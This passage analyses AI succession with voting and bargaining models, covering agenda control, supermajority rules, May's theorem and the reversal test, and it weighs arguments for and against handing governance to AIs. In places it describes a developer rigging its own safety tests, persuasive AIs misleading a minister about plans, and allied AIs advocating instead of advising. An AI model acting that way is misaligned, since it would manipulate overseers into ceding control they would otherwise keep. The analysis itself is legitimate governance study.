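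Suppose that neither the company nor the minister knows how much authority for AIs would be best for her. On a scale where 0 is the present arrangement and the company wants 100, her best point is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100, with negative numbers meaning less authority than AIs have now. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its best point. Without evidence, her best guess is 0, so she refuses every increase.

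The company's best strategy is a test that reveals only whether the voter's best point is above −33. When it is, which happens two times in three, her best guess rises to 33 and she accepts a proposal of 67. If she knew her best point exactly, she would accept 67 only when that point was above 33, which happens one time in three. In a third of all cases, then, a truthful report leads her to approve a plan she would have refused with full information. On average she gains nothing from the test, and the company gets the whole benefit.

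Kim and colleagues show that the company can't improve on this with a more detailed test. Being able to persuade helps a proposer most when the two sides start far apart, as they would in many disputes over succession.

A developer that designs its own safety tests could do the same thing by choosing a convenient pass mark. The minister would be better protected if she, or somebody who shared her interests, chose the questions and saw the full results. The model also assumes that the company commits to a test before it knows the answer. If it already knows and can just tell her, she has no reason to believe it, because it wants her approval whatever the truth is. The case of an expert proposer is probably more relevant to AI succession, but Kim and colleagues leave it to future research.

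Voters may also be unsure what will happen if they refuse. For example, a developer could know far more than the public about how close its rivals are. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyses a setter who alone knows the outcome of a failed vote, so voters can infer something about that outcome from the proposal. In *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks, 1993), the setter also doesn't know the voters' preferences, and it asks for less than it would if the voters knew the reversion point.

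### When the proposer is more capable than the voters

A very capable AI could find many more workable plans than a human company. In the cherry-picking model, this makes agreement harder. With three plans or fewer, the minister approves any plan she can't evaluate. As the number of plans grows without limit, the company almost always proposes a plan that helps both sides, but the approval rate falls to 25 percent because she approves only the plans she understands.

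Faster search can do the same damage. In another version of the model, the proposer looks for plans one after another and decides when to stop, and delay hurts both sides. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that when the proposer searches twice as fast, its payoff is 44 percent lower and the responder's is 35 percent lower. A fast searcher can pass over modest plans and hold out for one that mostly benefits itself, and the responder knows this. A deadline that could arrive at any moment might help both, because it makes holding out riskier.

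Most of the remedies weaken as the proposer becomes more capable. A promise doesn't help much if nobody can check whether the proposer has kept it. A menu helps only if it is broad compared with the full set of plans, which the minister can't see. Experts may fall behind the proposer. She could ask other AIs to evaluate the proposals, which might work well if they were trained by a rival and gained nothing from succession. If they shared the proposer's interests, they would argue for its proposals instead of advising her.

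Governments with few experts might do better to concentrate them. Ali, Mihm and Siga show that when proposers have to work to find good plans, a reviewer with little attention to spare should give it all to one of several similar proposers and neglect the rest. A proposer who expects careful review works harder to find something worth approving. Applied to AI, this would favour studying one company's plans thoroughly over skimming everyone's.

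The minister's rule of approving only what she can evaluate holds up best because it needs no cooperation from the proposer. But it requires her to know when she understands a plan, and in the model she is never wrong about this. In reality a persuasive AI might convince her that she understood a plan when she didn't, and the rule would then protect her much less.

The rule is close to informed consent in medicine, which requires a patient to understand what a treatment involves and what would happen without it. In the eight-plan example, about 38 percent of all approvals come from a minister who can't evaluate the plan. These include every approval of a harmful plan, about 6 percent of the total. If she approved only plans she understood, she would avoid that risk but refuse three-quarters of the proposals, nearly all of them good for her.

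People may also become less able to give informed consent as they hand decisions over to AIs. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people might let AIs choose their jobs, partners and votes because deciding is tiring, and that citizens without autonomy can't vote freely. If the minister came to rely on AI advice and could evaluate only one plan in eight instead of one in four, the share of proposals that pass would halve to 17 percent, and both payoffs would also halve. Voters who expect to decide on succession later therefore have a reason to practise judging such plans now, while AIs still make few of the decisions.

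## Whether a human-led reversion point favours humanity

Anyone who thinks a human-led default is unfair can draw on the setter and veto-player models. If a group can't agree on AI succession, a default outcome holds, and changing that default can change the result even if the voters and their views stay the same. Supermajority and unanimity rules strengthen this effect because they make the default harder to leave. Making a human-led world the reversion point is therefore a substantive choice that favours the people who prefer that world.

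It is hard to deny that some policy is always in force. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, endorses a remark by Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom that a government chooses a policy even when it does nothing. Rae argues that this holds even for decisions such as awarding medals, where honouring one hero doesn't prevent a government from honouring another. The real options are complete lists of heroes, and choosing one list excludes every other. The same is true of the powers a country might give to AIs. With ten such powers there are 1,024 possible lists, including the empty one, and exactly one is in force at any time.

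The default usually changes the result, but not always. If anyone may make a rival proposal and a simple majority decides, the five blocs from the earlier examples end up at 30, whatever the default is.

The weakest step is the conclusion, because a human-led reversion point doesn't always help the people who want a human-led world. With a setter at 90 and simple majority rule, a reversion point of 0 leads to an outcome of 60, while a reversion point of 30 would stay in place. The bloc that wants no transfer at all is therefore better off with a reversion point of 30. A reversion point of 0 reliably favours the people who prefer it only if they can block changes to it, with a veto or by controlling the proposals.

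### Voting rules that treat both options alike

A theorem supports the claim about supermajority rules. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, asked which rules are even-handed when a group chooses between two options. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, writes each voter's preference as 1, 0 or −1. The rule turns the list of preferences into a group decision of 1, 0 or −1, where 0 is a tie.

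May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result. It must count every voter alike (anonymity). It must treat the two options alike (neutrality), so that if every voter reverses their preference, the result reverses too. And if one option is tied or winning and a voter then moves towards it, that option must win.

For the proof, suppose six people split three to three between succession and a human-led world. If the rule picked succession, it would have to pick the human-led world once everyone reversed their preference. But the split would still be three to three, and a rule that counts every voter alike must give the same result for the same split. So the result must be a tie. If one opponent of succession then changes sides, succession must win, and it must keep winning as more people switch to it. The same reasoning applies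 to the human-led world, so the rule must be simple majority rule.

Suppose succession needs four votes out of five. If three people vote for it, the human-led world stays. If all five then reverse their preferences, only two vote for succession, and the human-led world still stays. The result is the same even though every voter has switched sides, so the rule isn't neutral.

Writers disagree about whether a supermajority rule favours an option or a group of people. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that these rules preserve anonymity, which leaves only neutrality in dispute. Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market* quotes the economist Anthony Downs, who thought that any rule stricter than a simple majority gives each member of the minority more weight than each member of the majority. The two views are compatible. Under a four-fifths rule, any two of the five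 voters can block a change, whoever they are, but only those who prefer the default would use this power.

The size of the advantage depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of five voters is equally likely to support or oppose a change, independently of the others.

| Votes needed for the change | Chance that a supporter gets the result he or she wants | Chance that an opponent does |
|---|---|---|
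| Three | 69% | 69% |
| Four | 31% | 94% |
| Five | 6% | 100% |

A voter who doesn't know which side they will be on has a 69 percent chance of agreeing with the result under simple majority, about 63 percent if four must agree, and 53 percent under unanimity. Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority is the best rule for a voter in this position.

One could make a four-fifths rule satisfy the neutrality condition by requiring four votes for either option and treating any other result as a tie. But during a tie the group would still have to live under one of the options, and that would be the default.

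### The case for unanimity and Rae's objection

The best-known defence of strict rules is James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Its chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* starts from the costs that other people's decisions impose on an individual. When several owners drill into the same pool of oil, for example, each one's drilling leaves less for the others. A collective limit could help them all, but if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with more modern equipment may get a quota that suits the others but not him. He is safe from such costs only if every decision requires his consent.

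A unanimity rule does not have to block every change that hurts somebody, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours by more than a filter would cost, some payment would persuade both sides to agree to install the filter. Buchanan and Tullock treat everyone's agreement, after any compensation, as the test of whether a change is worth making.

Because bargaining is costly, they don't conclude that every decision should be unanimous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a citizen expects other people's decisions to cost her 10 under simple majority, 6 under a four-fifths rule and nothing under unanimity. If reaching those decisions costs her 3, 5 and 14, the totals are 13, 11 and 14, so she should choose the four-fifths rule. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) stresses that Buchanan did not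 want every individual to have a veto, and that he left open which point between majority rule and unanimity is best.

This reasoning suits a long series of decisions better than a single one. The citizen accepts a rule because she can't tell which side she will be on, and because she expects to win some votes and lose others. On AI succession, many people already know which side they are on, and there may be only one vote that matters. If the bloc at 90 loses under a four-fifths rule, or the bloc at 0 loses under simple majority, there may be no later decision to make up for the loss.

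Rae's main objection is that universal consent is logically impossible. If some people want a change and others don't, some of them must live with an outcome they reject, and a unanimity rule ensures that it is always the people who want the change. Rae gives the example of a man with 27 fur coats, who under unanimity can refuse to sell the last one even if the money would feed someone else's sick child.

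Rae also describes forms of unanimity that don't protect the existing situation. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted unanimous consent to continue public spending as well as to increase it. John C. Calhoun, who had opposed federal tariffs on behalf of South Carolina, needed a doctrine that would give his state a remedy against existing policies as well as new ones. Unanimity therefore doesn't settle the default, since a rule that humans stay in charge only while everyone keeps agreeing to it is also a unanimity rule.

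The foreword to *The Calculus of Consent* rejects the charge that the book's approach is conservative, on the grounds that it inspired many studies of alternative voting procedures. It did, but that doesn't answer Rae's objection, which is about what a veto protects. Rae concedes that every other rule lets some people impose changes on others. Since a veto and its alternatives both overrule some people, consent alone can't show which is better.

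### Why an uneven rule might be right

A rule can be justified without being neutral. A criminal trial deliberately favours acquittal, and few people call this unfair to prosecutors. In *Counting the Many*, her history of supermajority rules, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg finds that Rousseau and Condorcet defended supermajority rules in cases like this, where one kind of mistake would be much graver than the other.

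Schwartzberg (2014), in *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism*, argues that supermajority rules arbitrarily favour one minority and can entrench bad norms, including injustices that date from a constitution's founding. For constitutional changes she prefers majority votes spread over time. She told CMC Forum in 2023 that a slower, more complicated process doesn't have to involve a supermajority. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that her remedy also favours the status quo, since a change has to win more than once. Both accept that existing arrangements deserve some protection, so they disagree mainly about how much and by what means.

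Unequal stakes don't by themselves justify a rule that favours one outcome. If a mistaken succession would be nineteen times as bad as a mistaken refusal, a careful voter should support succession only if it is at least 95 percent likely to go well. Voters can apply that standard under simple majority rule, so adding a supermajority requirement may count the same danger twice.

A stricter rule is more useful as protection against voters' errors. Suppose each of five voters independently misjudges succession one time in ten.

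| Votes needed for succession | Chance of approving a bad succession | Chance of rejecting a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

If good and bad successions are equally likely, the four-fifths rule does better than simple majority when a bad succession is more than nine times as bad as missing a good one. Unanimity does better than the four-fifths rule only when that ratio is above about 730. People who think a bad succession would mean extinction may well accept a ratio that high.

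However, the voters' errors may not be independent. If all five rely on the same AI for advice and it misleads them, they will all make the same mistake, and the strictest rule will be as likely as the loosest to approve a bad succession.

### Permanence, consent and the burden of proof

The strongest reason to favour a human-led world is that a mistaken succession may be permanent, while a mistaken delay may be reversible. Bentham's Bulldog objects that leaving power with humans can also be irreversible, since humans have often locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. On this view, it isn't obvious why humans who might hand power to AIs are less risky than AIs who might hand it back. Human control is probably easier to reverse, because capable AIs could still argue for a transfer, whereas humans who have given up power may have no way to insist on its return. Bentham's Bulldog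 accepts part of this, and wants any early handoff to include a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which humans could retake control.

Delaying succession can also do harm. Some threats may develop faster than humans can respond to them, and Bentham's Bulldog expects the decisions that follow superintelligence to be difficult and urgent. But some benefits of AI don't depend on succession. For example, AIs can help find a cure for a disease while humans still decide whether to approve it. Delay is worst for those who would benefit only if AIs made the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog's main examples are wild animals and future digital minds, whose interests humans might go on ignoring even if AIs advised otherwise.

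A second defence is that people alive today have a claim not to lose control of their societies without their consent. If each person has this claim separately, one refusal among eight billion people would block succession forever. If humanity has it as a group, a majority vote might be enough, in which case the claim would justify holding a vote but not requiring a supermajority. Bentham's Bulldog doubts the claim is very strong, because people already hand decisions to elected representatives and few people object to denying children the vote. But voters can remove their representatives and children grow up to vote, while humans might have no way to regain control after a complete succession.

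A third defence is that people who propose a change should have to prove their case. This defence depends on what counts as a change. If AIs are gradually taking over decisions anyway, keeping a human-led world requires new laws or a treaty, and the supporters of human control are the ones proposing a change. They can still argue that transferring decisions to AIs needs a justification, but a preference for inaction isn't enough to support that conclusion.

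### AIs and future minds without a vote

Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and argues that if they are very numerous, only disenfranchising them could prevent a handoff. In that case, a human-led default would protect a small minority against almost everyone else.

But May's theorem and the other results about voting rules assume a fixed list of voters, whereas this decision changes the list. Whether there will be trillions of digital minds depends partly on whether humans or AIs are in charge. If future minds count according to their expected number, the option that would create the most minds gets the most votes, even if not being created would have been no loss to them. Counting only minds that already exist would let today's voters settle everything for those who come later.

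A related problem is that people can copy AIs. If every copy had a vote, a company that ran a million copies of one model could outvote a large city. A rule that counted every voter alike would favour whoever owned the most computers. One solution is to give digital minds representatives without making their influence proportional to their number. That would protect some of their interests, but humans would probably choose the representatives at first.

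How much this matters also depends on whether AIs can be conscious, which nobody has established. Bentham's Bulldog argues that even a small chance matters, given how many digital minds there could be. This is a good reason to give weight to their welfare but a weaker reason to give them control. A human government could ban the mistreatment of digital minds without handing over its powers, just as governments protect animals without letting them vote. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans would do this reliably, and the way people treat animals makes the doubt reasonable.

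### Whether humans are good enough judges

The case for handing over to AIs rests largely on human failings. Bentham's Bulldog argues that earlier societies almost all committed grave moral errors, such as slavery or the torture of prisoners, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. AI advice might not be enough to correct such errors. People often ignore moral arguments they accept, and the mistakes that persist tend to be the ones they least want to correct.

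Bentham's Bulldog roughly estimates how much value is at stake. If there are objective moral truths, AIs that reason well about ethics might find them and use the universe's resources accordingly. If there are none, the AIs could follow a compromise between reasonable moral views, which might be worth less than a tenth as much as the best possible world. A future that nobody steers by moral argument might be worth less than a tenth as much as that compromise. These guesses depend heavily on the idea that most possible value lies in a few very good outcomes.

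Bentham's Bulldog compares human vetoes to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works when both sides have the same aim, as in chess, but less well when their aims differ. An architect may know far more about buildings than a client does, but the client can still refuse a house he doesn't want to live in. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that many of the decisions humans could veto mainly affect other beings, so humans are not deciding only for themselves.

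The case may be less hostile to a human-led default than it seems. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to meet several conditions before they make most important decisions, such as having consistent preferences and being willing to revise their values. One test might be a survey of professional philosophers on whether the AIs are better than the best humans at philosophy. Governments could also require leading AIs from several developers to agree on a plan, while investigators check for collusion. Humans would stay in charge until the AIs pass, which amounts to a human-led reversion point, except that Bentham's Bulldog would hand over sooner if the alternative were worse. The disagreement is about how hard it should be to leave the default, since Bentham's Bulldog worries that efforts to prevent a handoff now could prevent it for good.

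Some opponents of succession think that people are entitled to want their own lives, families and societies to continue without proving that this is best for the universe, just as parents don't have to show that their child deserves their love more than other children do. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if people would change their aims after better reflection, they have a reason to change them now, just as a thirsty person has a reason not to drink something they don't know is poisoned.

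The opponents' rejoinder is a strong defence of how someone votes. Voters don't have to justify their ballots, and a wish to go on governing ourselves is as good a reason as most. But the rejoinder doesn't justify a rule that gives some voters an advantage. Some humans want succession and can appeal to that wish just as sincerely, as could AIs with interests of their own. An extra advantage for the human-led world needs a reason that doesn't depend on which side someone is on, such as the danger of a permanent mistake.

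### Would the same voters restore a human-led world?

The reversal test is one way to find out whether opposition to succession is just attachment to the present. It asks whether moving a quantity in the opposite direction would be any better. Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue in *The Reversal Test* that when a quantity has a wide range, few of its values can be better than all their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Someone who doesn't want AIs to have more authority passes the test if they want AIs to have less than they do now.

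The test is of little use for a world at 0, because the scale goes no lower. Bostrom and Ord also concede that it is less conclusive for very large changes. A wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point, and a move to complete succession would cross the whole scale.

Swapping the default is more useful. Suppose that AIs already run the world, exactly as well as a voter expects them to after succession. Would that voter bring back human rule? In the five-bloc example, the blocs at 0, 15 and 30 would, and the blocs at 60 and 90 wouldn't. Each bloc would prefer the same world if humans were in charge, so none has status quo bias. Yet if switching requires four votes, neither side has enough, and whichever world exists will continue.

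Real voters may be less consistent. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable service, and 60.2 percent of them preferred to keep it, while 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service and only 5.8 percent wanted the more reliable one. People might similarly come to accept whichever kind of government they were used to, though they probably care more about who governs them than about power cuts.

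Choosing to keep whichever world one starts in isn't proof of bias, however, because the transition itself causes losses. Suppose a voter would lose 45 under human rule and 55 under AI rule, and would lose another 20 by switching in either direction. Starting from human rule, the voter loses 45 by staying and 75 by switching. Starting from AI rule, the voter loses 55 by staying and 65 by switching. The voter should stay both times. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord claim, and that people who prefer the status quo can meet its burden of proof in a way that the two overlooked.

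Bostrom and Ord designed a second test that takes transition costs into account. In their example, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to offset it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before the poison. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. So, they argue, the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

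A version for succession might start with a long war that damages human governments so badly that AIs have to take over many of their decisions to keep public services at the old standard. After the war the governments recover. If people would let the AIs keep the powers, they have a reason to consider a similar transfer without a war. Many people would take the powers back, just as they expect a government to give up emergency powers, and this isn't as absurd as poisoning the water. They may care who decides as well as how good the decisions are. Bostrom and Ord's tests deal only with consequences and leave open whether there are other moral constraints, so a voter who objects to losing self-government can pass both tests and still refuse the transfer.

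### Is any default neutral?

One candidate for the reversion point is a coin toss. If the voters can't agree, heads means a fully human-led world and tails means complete succession. Suppose these outcomes are 100 points apart and each bloc's loss equals the distance between its ideal point and the outcome. Every bloc then has an expected loss of 50 from the toss, wherever its ideal point is, so each will accept any proposal within 50 points of its ideal.

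| Rule | Outcome with a setter at 90 | Outcome with a setter at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80 | 0 |
| Four of five | 65 | 10 |
| Unanimity | 50 | 40 |

Under unanimity, the blocs end up near the middle whoever makes the proposal. But the toss is equally bad for everyone only because of how the example measures losses. If losses grew with the square of the distance, the toss would be worse for the blocs at the ends of the scale than for those in the middle. Somebody also has to decide which two worlds heads and tails stand for. And if the group repeated the toss after every failed vote, succession would be almost certain, since tails is permanent, heads lasts only until the next toss, and the chance of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand.

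Another candidate is a split, in which humans control some domains or resources and AIs control the rest. The split has to be measured in some unit, and any unit favours somebody. In Bentham's Bulldog's compromise, humans keep the solar system, which is a tiny part of the universe by volume but contains almost everything that most people care about. Giving each side an equal number of domains would be just as arbitrary, because the count depends on whether the army and the police are one domain or two.

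If one side cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, they need no common unit of value. Suppose humans value the whole solar system at 95 and the rest of the universe at 5. An AI that knows this could make one share 53 percent of the solar system and the other share everything else. Humans would value the first at about 50.4 and the second at about 49.7, so they would choose the first. Each side would get at least half by its own measure, but humans would get far less than under Bentham's Bulldog's compromise. Any split would also last only as long as both sides could defend it.

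A straight majority vote between two named options needs no reversion point except to break ties, and May's theorem singles it out as neutral. Between 0 and 100, the five blocs would choose 0, the human-led world, by three votes to two. Between 0 and 50, they would choose 50 by three votes to two, because 50 is closer than 0 to the ideal point of the bloc at 30. So whoever names the options still has a good deal of power, and May's theorem doesn't extend to three or more options. Voters also have to agree beforehand on who may vote, and AIs and future minds make that question difficult.

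A further problem is that if the human-led world wins, its opponents can ask for another vote, but if complete succession wins, there may never be another. Suppose a temporary majority for succession has a 5 percent chance of appearing in each annual vote. Over twenty years, the chance that succession wins at least once is about 64 percent, even if most people oppose it in most years. Repeated voting therefore strongly favours the option that can't be undone, even though each vote is neutral.

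Schwartzberg's spaced majority votes could correct some of this. Requiring succession to win two votes a year apart would prevent a brief surge of support from deciding the matter, and would delay a lasting majority by only a year. Posner is right that this favours the status quo, but here it also offsets an advantage the permanent option already has.
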